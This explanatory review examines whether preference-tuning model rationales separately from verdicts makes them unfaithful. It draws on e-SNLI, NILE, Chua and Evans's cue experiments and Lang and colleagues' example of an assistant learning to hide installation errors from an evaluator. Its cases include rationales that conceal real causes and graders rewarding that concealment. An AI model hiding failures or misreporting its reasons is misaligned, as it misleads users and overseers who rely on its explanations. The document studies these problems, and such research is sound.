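# Does training a model's rationales for quality, separately from its verdicts, make them unfaithful?

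## Verdicts, rationales and faithfulness: the background

Many AI models now give a reason with each decision. In content moderation, for example, a platform gives the model its rules and a user's post, and the model outputs "remove" with a sentence such as "this post threatens a named person, which the rules forbid". That sentence may not give the real cause of the removal, though anyone who reads it, including the user, will assume it does. The model might have reacted to a single slur and would have removed the post even without the threat. The sentence about threats might appear because such sentences often accompany removals in the training data.

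The question is whether a common way of training makes this mismatch worse. Developers usually train the decisions against correct answers, but train the reasons against ones that people wrote or a score for how good the text looks. The reasons could therefore become more convincing while their connection to the decisions weakens.

OpenAI released a moderation model of this type in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content and outputs a conclusion along with its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while reaching the decision. OpenAI trained an internal forerunner by rewarding decisions that matched the correct judgments of human experts. In its *Technical Report* (2025) on the released model, OpenAI states that it put no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning text, and that this text can contain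 invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. Reasons can therefore misdescribe decisions even when nobody has trained them to look good, so a test of whether such training makes them unfaithful should look for *decoupling*, a fall in the dependence between the content of the reasons and what drives the decisions. Detecting decoupling requires measuring this dependence before and after the training.

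### Verdicts and rationales

A *verdict* is a model's decision on a case, such as a class label, a score or a choice between two answers. A *rationale* is the reason given for it. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations, and one of their examples shows the two main forms of rationale. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence describes a white race dog running on a track, and the second describes a white race dog running around his yard. The correct label is "contradiction".

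An *extractive* rationale consists of words from the input, such as "track" and "yard". A *free-text* rationale is new writing. For this pair, the human-written rationale in the e-SNLI dataset is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." It states a fact that neither sentence contains, which is why researchers prefer free text for tasks that need background knowledge.

Extractive rationales are easier to check than free-text ones, because a researcher can delete the chosen words from the input and see whether the verdict changes. A free-text rationale may share no words with the input, so there is often nothing obvious to delete.

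Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for human rationales: extra supervision on the task itself, training data for models that explain their own predictions, and a standard for evaluating the explanations that models produce. A developer who trains a model on human rationales and then scores it against more of them measures only how well it imitates people.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The central distinction, between plausibility and faithfulness, comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the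 explanation shows how the model reached that forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge. The *quality* of a rationale, meaning how good it looks to a human or model grader who sees only the text, is a matter of plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of explanations. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. The tests should not rely on correct labels either, since an explanation should be faithful whether the model's answer is right or wrong. An explanation's usefulness is also weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better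 with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would misrepresent how the model reached every answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. A critic can therefore refute almost any explanation method with a counterexample, and many papers had done so by 2020. They propose asking *how* faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. This graded view makes it useful to compare faithfulness before and after training, since training may lower it without eliminating it.

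However, nobody can measure faithfulness directly. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Faithfulness requires such consistency, so failing a test is evidence against faithfulness, but passing does not establish it, because the parts of a model that produce the answer and the parts that produce the explanation may not even share parameters. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, take a similar view of *rationale–label consistency*, which is how well a rationale supports or predicts the verdict beside it. For example, a rationale about threats fails this test beside the verdict "keep" but passes beside "remove", whether or not the threat influenced the verdict.

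Making a rationale easier to check does not ensure that it reflects the computation behind the verdict. *VARM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on abusive speech in Chinese, requires models to state whom a post attacks, what stance its author takes and several other points, in a form that a program can score. This catches a model that gives the right label but misidentifies the target. *VARM-Bench* uses the phrase "verifiable reasoning" only for this kind of check and explicitly claims no access to the model's underlying computation.

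### Pipeline, joint model, separate explainer

A *pipeline* is two models in sequence. The first reads the case and writes or selects a rationale; the second sees only the rationale and decides. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) explain in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that researchers have described this design as "faithful by construction" because the verdict cannot draw on anything the rationale leaves out. They caution that the second model might respond to something superficial in the rationale, such as its word count. They also point out that the first model can hardly argue for a verdict without having settled on one, and that this implicit choice stays hidden.

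Pipelines also fit some tasks badly. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A deciding model that sees this rationale and the options, but not the question, must solve a different and stranger problem.

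A *joint model* produces both the verdict and the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues built theirs from one copy of the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a language model, whereas the pipeline needed two copies. The joint model also did better on the tasks, and they describe this design as the most common one for free-text rationales. But nothing forces its two outputs to have the same basis. They note that a large enough model could learn to imitate human rationales well and label correctly without relying on shared information in its parameters.

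With a *separate explainer*, a classifier decides and another component then writes a justification. The classifier does not depend on the explainer, so, as Lyu and colleagues observe, there is no guarantee that the text matches the classifier's reasoning. Explainers are usually trained on explanations that people wrote, which makes this worse because it explicitly optimizes them for plausibility alone.

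### Before or after the verdict

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If the verdict comes first, the rationale cannot have influenced it and can only be a report on a decision already made.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) first had models label posts from the social network Bluesky under its moderation policy. For posts that Bluesky itself had moderated, they then asked the models for a short justification and supporting excerpts from the policy. When two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, chose the same label, they also cited the policy's rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. The citations are clearly related to the labels, but this doesn't show that the cited rules had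 any part in producing them, because a model that has just labeled a post "rude" can find the rule on rudeness afterwards.

When a model writes its rationale before its verdict, the rationale is part of the input for the verdict and can affect it, but doesn't have to. Lyu and colleagues point out that a predictor given both the case and the rationale may ignore the rationale entirely, and so may a single model that writes its reasoning and answer as one continuous string.

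Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use two terms for faithfulness in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. A rationale has *explanatory faithfulness* if it reflects how the model decided, and *causal faithfulness* if the verdict depends on it. A rationale can have explanatory faithfulness whether it comes before or after the verdict, but it can have causal faithfulness only if it comes before.

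Whether the rationale comes before or after the verdict also affects how training on rationales can change the verdicts. If the rationale comes first, it is part of the verdict's input, so this training may shift the verdicts too. If it comes after, the training doesn't change that input, but it can still affect the verdicts through shared weights when one model produces both.

### The training signals

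Developers usually train the verdict with a *label loss*. For a case x with correct label y, the penalty is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The penalty is zero at a probability of 1, about 0.7 at 0.5 and about 2.3 at 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty. The model can learn to use any feature of the input that helps predict the label, including one that no moderator would accept as a reason.

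*Imitation* of human rationales, called supervised fine-tuning, applies the same penalty to text. At each position, the model receives the case and the human rationale up to that point, and the penalty is the negative log of the probability it gives to the next word the person wrote. The people who wrote the rationales were justifying the correct label and knew nothing about the model's computation.

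Writing good examples is laborious, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than producing a good one. *Preference tuning* exploits this by training a model towards outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. The stand-in is a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model's scores must then account for their choices through the formula

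P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an output that leads by two points has an 88% chance. A high score means only that people would probably choose that output over the alternatives. Lambert stresses that the chosen output is often incorrect and only better than the alternative shown.

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N candidates, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the top one. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the weights to push the model towards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lambert warns that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, so a model can over-optimize it.

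*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. If w is the preferred output and l the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β log [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the method discourages departures from π_ref. Each step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger change where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly.

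All of these preference methods work on rationales. A developer can show a grader two justifications for the same removal and train the model towards the one the grader prefers. Because the verdicts are identical, the grader's choice depends on the text, and the grader can't tell from the text what caused the removal.

### What "trained separately" can mean

People use the phrase for three arrangements, and a result from one does not automatically carry over to the others.

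Joint models are usually trained with separate losses on shared weights. The label loss and the imitation loss adjust the same parameters, so training on rationales can change verdicts, and vice versa. But neither loss compares the rationale with the causes of the verdict, and sharing weights may or may not keep the rationale consistent with those causes.

In the *separate models* arrangement, a classifier gives the verdict and an explainer writes the rationale, with no training signal passing between them. Training the explainer to write better rationales leaves the classifier unchanged, so any decoupling must come entirely from changes in the text. A pipeline also consists of separate models, and Wiegreffe and colleagues trained the two halves of theirs independently. But in a pipeline, the model that gives the verdict takes the rationale as input, so changing the rationales can change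 the verdicts.

*Separate rewards* can apply to a single set of model weights, with one score for the verdict, such as for matching expert judgments, and another for the rationale. The rationale's score need not depend on a reader's taste. Cheah and colleagues describe an earlier system, MARIO, that rewarded a rationale for making an outside judge model more likely to predict the correct label. They object that this favors persuasive justifications, which may keep the model from disclosing its own biases. A model trained with two such rewards can earn both by giving a correct verdict and an attractive rationale, even if the two are unrelated.

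## Why a separate quality score could break the link

Suppose two moderation models remove a post that contains a slur and a threat. Model A removes it because of the slur and model B because of the threat, but both write "this post threatens a named person". The grader reads the same post, verdict and rationale in each case, so it gives both models the same score, although only model B's rationale is faithful.

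Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, apply this argument to preference tuning, where a model can earn a high score with an explanation that suits the grader, regardless of how it reached the answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, consider this a more fundamental problem than a grader's preference for long answers. Better reward design could in principle correct for length, but a grader that reads only the text would still be unable to see the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that if people cannot judge faithfulness, they cannot label training data for it either.

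The missing evidence lies in the models' verdicts on other posts. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this holds, models A and B, which reason differently, must disagree about some post, perhaps one with the slur and no threat. A researcher can look for such disagreements by altering the input, but an ordinary quality score is based on one post at a time.

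In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of the argument that applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software while the human evaluator reads only a log, and the assistant can use a setting that hides error messages. When the log has no message about the installation, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software. The assistant learns to hide errors if the evaluator rarely suspects hiding, but has no incentive to if the evaluator is suspicious enough.

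Training on an evaluator's ratings generally favors what looks best to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues show that if the resulting policy is not truly the best one, then the evaluator overrates it more than the best policy, or it gives up real performance to avoid being underrated, or both. They say the result extends to DPO. Their theorem concerns hidden facts about the world, so it applies to a model's hidden computation only by analogy, though in both cases the evaluator must judge without seeing everything relevant.

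### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers. A moderation model removes some posts because they contain a certain slur, which it uses as a shortcut. The posts also contain language that could pass for a threat. Before tuning, the model writes one of two rationales for these removals, each half the time. The first accurately gives the slur as the reason, and the grader scores it 0.4. The second gives the apparent threat, a more respectable-sounding reason, and the grader scores it 0.8.

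In preference tuning, the penalty for leaving the starting model is usually β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof of the standard result that exactly one distribution maximizes the average score minus this penalty:

p(r) ∝ p₀(r) · exp(R(r) / β).

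Here r is a rationale, p₀(r) is its probability in the starting model, and R(r) is its score. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing the right-hand sides by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 0.2, the admission gets a weight of 0.5 · e² ≈ 3.7 and the respectable rationale gets 0.5 · e⁴ ≈ 27.3. The admission's share therefore falls from 50% to 3.7 / 31.0, or about 12%. The verdicts stay the same because both rationales accompany the same removal. Any reward for a correct verdict adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the shares. The slur still causes as many removals as before, but fewer of the rationales disclose its role.

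Stronger tuning makes the admission much rarer. It would keep a 40% share at β = 1 but only 2% at β = 0.1. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. With four candidates, the system outputs an admission only if all four are admissions, which happens about 6% of the time.

If the grader instead gives the admission 0.8 and the respectable rationale 0.4, the share of admissions rises from 50% to about 88% by the same calculation. A separate quality score can therefore make rationales more or less faithful, depending on whether the grader gives higher scores to rationales that state the real causes of the verdicts.

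Preferring admissions in general is not enough to make rationales match the causes of removals. The grader cannot see what caused a removal, so the score multiplies the odds of an admission by the same factor whether or not the slur was responsible. Suppose the starting model blames the slur in 70% of the removals the slur caused and in 10% of the others. A grader who prefers respectable reasons by 0.4 points moves these rates to 24% and 1.5%. A grader who prefers admissions by the same margin moves them to 95% and 45%, so the rationales for almost half the removals with some other cause now falsely blame the slur. The pattern varies with the starting rates, but under either grader, any ability to tell the two kinds of removal apart comes from the starting model. If β shrinks towards zero, that ability disappears too, and models A and B end up writing whichever rationale scores highest for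 the post and verdict.

Real rationales can be worded in many ways, and different wordings get different scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition that covers this case. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks. Tuning makes the trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's responses, the average of exp(R/β) is higher for those with the trait than for those without it.

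When tuning is light, the kind of rationale with the higher average score becomes more common. When it is heavy, the few highest-scoring responses dominate. To extend the illustration, suppose every admission scores 0.4, while nine in ten respectable rationales score 0.3 and the tenth scores 0.9. Admissions have the higher average (0.4 against 0.36), and at β = 1 their share rises slightly, to 50.5%. With heavier tuning, at β = 0.2, it drops to 36% because the model has learned to write more of the respectable rationales that score 0.9.

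Tuning only approximates this optimum in practice, but Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that agreeing and correcting often earned different rewards, and that these gaps caused drift in every configuration they considered. A developer could therefore get some warning by scoring a sample of the starting model's rationales before tuning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers an advance check for a related problem, in which rewards teach a model to make claims it cannot support. Its experiments cover only small models on a synthetic task, a code task and grade-school math.

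### What graders prefer

Some evidence suggests that real graders have the preference the illustration assumes. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions. A *cue* is a feature that a researcher adds to the input, or removes from it, to see whether it changes the verdict. One cue was a statement that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct. For questions where the cue had changed a model's answer, they sampled more responses until they had pairs that gave the same answer, with one response describing the cue's influence and the other omitting it. GPT-4o then rated each response from 0 to 10 on how well it followed instructions.

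Excluding draws, GPT-4o preferred the response that hid the influence in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. The figures broken down by cue are higher, from 65% to 100%, but some have very wide margins of error. Some prompts told the model not to let the cue bias it, which would justify marking down an admission, but the preference also appeared for cues without that instruction. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a substitute for the reward models that developers use, which they could not obtain. Ferreira and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf reward model, and it scored correct answers lower when they admitted using a forbidden hint.

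Chua and Evans suggest why a grader might unintentionally favor rationales that hide a cue's influence. Without evidence that the cue changed the answer, a grader can mistake a true admission for an invention. Users may also prefer a simple argument to one with hesitation and backtracking. Length matters too, because the shorter response in each of Chua and Evans's pairs was the one hiding the influence 69% to 82% of the time. Human raters also have their own preferences, including for rationales that reveal the verdict.

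None of this shows what happens to a model after tuning. It shows only that the gap between 0.4 and 0.8 has real counterparts.

### Why the link might hold

The illustration holds the verdicts fixed. In a joint model, training the rationales may also change the verdicts, because both use the same weights. If learning to write about threats makes the model better at detecting them, its verdicts may start to depend on threats, which would make the respectable rationale more accurate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a design that prevents this. It trains honest reports in an adapter, a small set of added weights, and switches the adapter off while the model does its main task, so the training cannot affect the main behavior. The paper notes that training the shared weights instead could reduce performance, but does not discuss whether it might bring verdicts and reasons closer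 together.

Because the weights are shared, training rationales for quality can also shift verdicts toward the one whose rationales score higher. Suppose the starting model removes a borderline post half the time, and both verdicts earn the same reward. If its rationales for removing the post score 0.8 and its rationales for keeping it score 0.6, the formula gives a removal rate of 73% at β = 0.2. The model now removes some posts partly because removal is easier to justify, and its rationales are unlikely to mention that.

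When the rationale comes first, a sentence such as "this post threatens a named person" can be a real cause of the verdict, even if the model learned to write it through training on the quality score. But a slur in the post may have prompted that sentence, in which case the slur influences the verdict through a rationale that doesn't mention it. Pan and colleagues report a similar finding for models trained to imitate the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The trained models' reasoning changed their answers but didn't acknowledge the real reasons.

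A verdict may depend on having a rationale without depending on what the rationale says. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning, as measured by altering the reasoning text, brought no measurable gain in faithfulness. The paper's explanation is that a model can come to need *some* text in that position without relying more on its content.

When a model writes its rationale first, admitting a cue's influence can also help it reach the right verdict. Chua and Evans point out that a model that writes down the professor's opinion can then consider that professors are usually experts but this one may have misread the question. A reward for correct answers alone might therefore encourage the model to mention the cue, and would never penalize it for that. DeepSeek-R1, trained mainly on such rewards, described the professor's influence in 59% of the answers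 it had changed, compared with 7% for a conventional model with the same base. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect.

Finally, developers can choose to reward admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report, in an output separate from its main answer, when it breaks instructions or takes unintended shortcuts. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers explain that this confession is rewarded solely for honesty and that the model keeps its reward for the main answer, so it loses no reward by admitting misbehavior. *Split Personality Training* reports that this method missed little misbehavior. It also describes a related method in which models trained to admit factual mistakes went on to admit hidden objectives.

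These results are encouraging for rationales, but confessions are often easier to check because a grader can compare them with the record of what the model did. That record shows whether the model broke an instruction, but it may not show whether a slur influenced a verdict. In a small reproduction of OpenAI's work, the blogger abhishuoza found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to verify its own work. A model that cannot tell what decided its verdict would therefore struggle to report it accurately.

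Some admissions may also be more acceptable than others. The reasoning models that Chua and Evans tested described the professor's influence in 47% to 68% of the answers it had changed, but they almost never admitted changing an answer because a user asked "Are you sure?" Chua and Evans speculate that the models treat deference to an expert as more acceptable to mention. If so, a quality score could make rationales more faithful about some causes and less faithful about others.

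### Telling the possibilities apart

Two measurements help distinguish these outcomes. *Reliance* is how much the verdicts change when a researcher removes the cue. The *acknowledgment rate* is the share of rationales that mention the cue.

| What tuning the rationales does | Reliance on the cue | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers respectable reasons, and the verdicts stay as they were | Unchanged | Falls |
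| Shared weights pull the verdict towards the stated reason | Falls | Falls, with less to acknowledge |
| The rationale comes first and decides the verdict | Falls if the rationale draws on other features; persists if the cue shapes the rationale | Falls if the grader dislikes admissions |
| The rationale comes first, and naming the cue helps the model weigh it | May fall, as the model can reject a bad cue | Rises |
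| The grader rewards specific admissions | Unchanged | Rises, perhaps also where the cue had no effect |

A fall in acknowledgment is therefore ambiguous by itself. If reliance on the cue falls by a similar amount, the rationales may be as faithful as before. A rise also needs checking, on cases where the cue made no difference, to find out how many of the new admissions are false.

Acknowledgment also can't fall much if it starts near zero. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's starting frequency. With the original scores and β = 0.2, an acknowledgment rate of 2% would drop to 0.3%, which a small test would probably miss. In such a model, decoupling may show up as growing reliance on a cue that the model still leaves out of its rationales. Pan and colleagues describe a model that, after training on answers alone, exploited a misleading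 signal more often but did not mention it more often in its reasoning.

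## e-SNLI: rationales learned by imitating people

The race-track example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in a 2018 paper of the same name. It adds human-written rationales to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a *premise*, a *hypothesis* and a label, which is "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral". For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The human rationale is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

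### How people wrote the rationales

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, received both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words they thought essential to the label, then wrote a rationale that reused at least half of those words. Automatic checks blocked very short rationales and copies of either sentence. The workers wrote one rationale for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

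Some answers were still empty templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these and had about 11% of the rationales rewritten. They also graded a random sample of 1,000, giving partial credit to rationales that made only some of the necessary points, and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was highest for entailment pairs, at 19.55%, partly because the hypothesis often repeats most of the premise and leaves little to explain.

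### The joint model

The joint model converts the two sentences into a single list of numbers. A classifier uses this list to choose the label, and a text decoder uses it to write the rationale. The decoder also receives a label as its first word, the correct one during training and the classifier's choice during testing, so the verdict comes before the rationale.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

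L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation.

The explanation loss adds up the penalties for every word, so it is much larger than the label loss. On the test set, the model gave each human-written word a typical probability of about 1 in 10.6. At that probability per word, a ten-word rationale has a loss of about 23.6, while a correct label given 70% probability has a loss of about 0.36. With α = 0.6, the weighted terms are about 9.4 and 0.2, so the rationale still makes up most of the total.

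Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the model with the best label accuracy on the validation set (α = 0.6), without considering the quality of the rationales. In NIPS's reviews of *e-SNLI* (2018), a reviewer of an earlier draft found this surprising and suggested optimizing something else.

The model labeled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same architecture trained without rationales, so learning to write rationales had almost no effect on accuracy. The verdicts may still have depended on different words, since two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

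The rationales were much worse than the labels. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test items, of which the model had labeled 80 correctly. With partial credit, the rationales for those 80 scored 34.68%, equivalent to about 28 correct rationales. In one example, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. One of the models they tested correctly chose "contradiction", but wrongly explained that nobody can look and eat simultaneously.

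BLEU, an automatic quality score, measures how much a text's wording overlaps with that of reference texts. The model's rationales scored 22.40 against the human ones, and human rationales scored 22.51 against each other. By this measure the model wrote about as well as people, although roughly two-thirds of the model's rationales that Camburu and colleagues checked were wrong. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task.

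### Writing the rationale first

Camburu and colleagues also built two pipelines that predict the label from the rationale alone. One uses attention, which lets the decoder draw on individual words in the two sentences instead of only a summary of them.

| Model | Label accuracy | Rationales graded correct |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Pipeline without attention | 81.59% | 49.8% |
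| Pipeline with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The pipelines lost a little over two points of accuracy and wrote better rationales, but they differed from the joint model in more than the order of verdict and rationale. Camburu and colleagues selected the pipelines for how well they predicted human rationales, and the joint model for its labels. The pipelines also had larger decoders, and their rationale writers were trained without a label loss. Attention seems to have mattered as much as any other difference, since the pipeline with attention scored 14 points above the simpler one, which scored 15 points above the joint model. Each percentage is based on only about 80 rationales, so its margin of error is roughly ten points either way.

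### Shortcuts and giveaways

Some words in SNLI's hypotheses hint at the label, a known flaw that makes the dataset useful for studying shortcuts. "Sleeping" and "nobody" are common in contradictions, and "outdoors" is common in entailments. Camburu and colleagues tested whether such hints also help with rationales. They trained one network to write rationales and another to predict labels, each from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test items, 66 labels were correct but only 6.83 rationales were, counting partial credit.

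Shortcuts that produce a correct label therefore rarely produce a correct rationale. The tenfold gap is somewhat exaggerated, because random guessing would get about a third of the labels right and almost none of the rationales. More importantly, the test does not show that a joint model with a correct rationale has avoided shortcuts. Its classifier could rely on the word "sleeping" while its decoder uses both sentences to write a sound argument. If anything, the result shows how labels and rationales could become decoupled, since a shortcut can be enough to achieve a low label loss but not a low explanation loss.

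The joint model's rationales also failed more often than its labels on unfamiliar text. On MultiNLI, which covers a wider range of writing and speech, the model labeled 57.16% of pairs correctly without further training. Among the correctly labeled pairs in the first 100, only 1.92% of rationales were correct, and most were nonsense or off-topic. The decoder may have failed to explain these correct labels because it relied on different features from the classifier, or simply because it was weak.

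In another experiment, a network that received only the human rationales recovered the correct label 96.83% of the time. This measures how consistent the rationales are with the labels. It cannot measure faithfulness, because people wrote the rationales and no model's verdict was involved. The workers tended to use different phrasing for each label, such as "X implies Y" for entailment and "cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction, so a network can often predict the label from the phrasing alone. Later researchers call this *leakage* and try to correct for it.

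A model that imitates the phrasing can also score well on consistency. A NIPS reviewer noted that in the draft, 99% of the model's labels agreed with its rationales but only 35.7% of the rationales were correct, and asked whether the rationales explained anything at all.

### Searching for contradictory rationales

A model's rationales can also conflict with each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such conflicts in the pipeline with attention. They first trained a reverse model that takes a premise and a rationale and writes a hypothesis to match. For each rationale the pipeline had produced, they then

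1. generated contradictory statements, by removing "not" or by moving its content into another label's template;
2. used the reverse model to write a hypothesis that might lead the pipeline to produce one of those statements;
3. ran the pipeline on the new hypothesis and checked whether its rationale exactly matched a statement on the list.

For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the pipeline labeled "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailment because "Snowboarding is done outside." For the same premise, it labeled "The guy is outside" as contradiction because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

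The search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs from 9,824 test items. Counting only the roughly 443 pairs with realistic hypotheses, the success rate was about 4.5%. The true rate could be higher, because the search counted only exact matches. Such contradictions are hard to find by reading. The researchers found none when they read through the first 50 test items and then smaller groups about women and snowboarding.

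A contradiction between rationales could mean that at least one of them misreports the decision, or that the model decided badly and reported it accurately. The second is a serious possibility here because this pipeline predicts its label from the rationale alone, so the false statement about snowboarding may have produced the wrong verdict.

*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) made the search faster and broader by taking opposites and unrelated nouns from a database of common knowledge. For WT5-base, a version of T5 trained to explain its labels, the search found contradictions on 12.88% of e-SNLI test items, compared with 2.19% for the older method. Higher-rated rationales were not reliably more consistent. On a set of commonsense questions, people rated WT5-base's rationales above those of another model, CAGE, but the search found contradictions on more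 items for WT5-base (0.95%) than for CAGE (0.42%).

Newer methods test a rationale with follow-up questions. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one guest at a charity dinner donates items and another hands out flyers. Asked who is giving, a model writes that the donor is giving items but chooses the other guest. The follow-up question is "Is donating items giving?" The model would have to answer no to be consistent with its choice.

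Developers can also train for consistency, but this may change the answers instead of making the rationales more accurate. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) describes training a model to answer related questions in line with its first explanation. This improved consistency by a relative 10%. In the paper's example, a model that explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can would learn to answer that penguins can fly.

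### NILE: one explainer for each label

Like Lyu and colleagues, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) object in *NILE* that a pipeline's first network must choose a label before it can generate a rationale for it. They add that the rationale's phrasing then reveals the label, so the second network needs only to recognize that phrasing.

Their system, NILE, has three explainers, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutral, and each is trained on human rationales for its label. For every pair of sentences, each explainer generates a rationale for its label. A separate model, the processor, receives the sentences and the rationales and scores the three labels. Researchers can then alter the rationales and see whether the verdict changes.

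In two designs of the first version of NILE, the processor apparently used an argument only to identify which label it was scoring, and then judged that label from the sentences. These designs scored the arguments separately, so deleting them made the processor's inputs for the three labels identical. It then had no way to choose, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 33.8%, about the level of guessing. When Kumar and Talukdar instead replaced each argument with a random one for the same label, written about a different sentence pair, accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%.

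To fix this, they added training examples with mismatched arguments and trained the processor to score the matching argument higher. Swapping in random arguments then cut accuracy to 32–35%, while accuracy with the original arguments stayed at about 91%, so the processor now depended on more than the phrasing. It might still be using something superficial, such as whether the argument shares words with the sentences, and Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that it could have learned other biases.

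In a comparison system, an ordinary classifier chooses the label and the system then displays the matching explainer's argument, so the verdicts do not depend on the rationales. Where the label was correct, human graders judged 90.44% of this system's rationales correct, compared with 90.44% and 90.55% for the two repaired versions of NILE. The rationales affected the verdicts only in NILE, but the grades did not reflect this difference.

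### What newer models have changed

Rationales have improved a lot since 2018. Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the 2018 pipeline with attention from pretrained language models. Where the label was right, graders judged 92.47% of the new pipeline's rationales correct, compared with 64.27% for the original, although the grading methods differed. Weak text generation therefore seems to be a large part of why the 2018 rationales were poor.

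*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared rationales by GPT-3, a large language model, with the human ones in e-SNLI. Crowdworkers preferred the human rationales by 63.6% to 24.8%, or by 49.6% to 40.7% when GPT-3's prompt contained better examples. GPT-3 received the correct label each time. It could write competitive rationales even for items that it labeled wrongly on its own, so it could justify verdicts that it would not have reached.

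Tests of faithfulness have also improved. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a test that inserts a word into the input. If the verdict changes but the new rationale does not mention the word, the rationale fails. The four types of model tested had similar results, with no consistent ranking.

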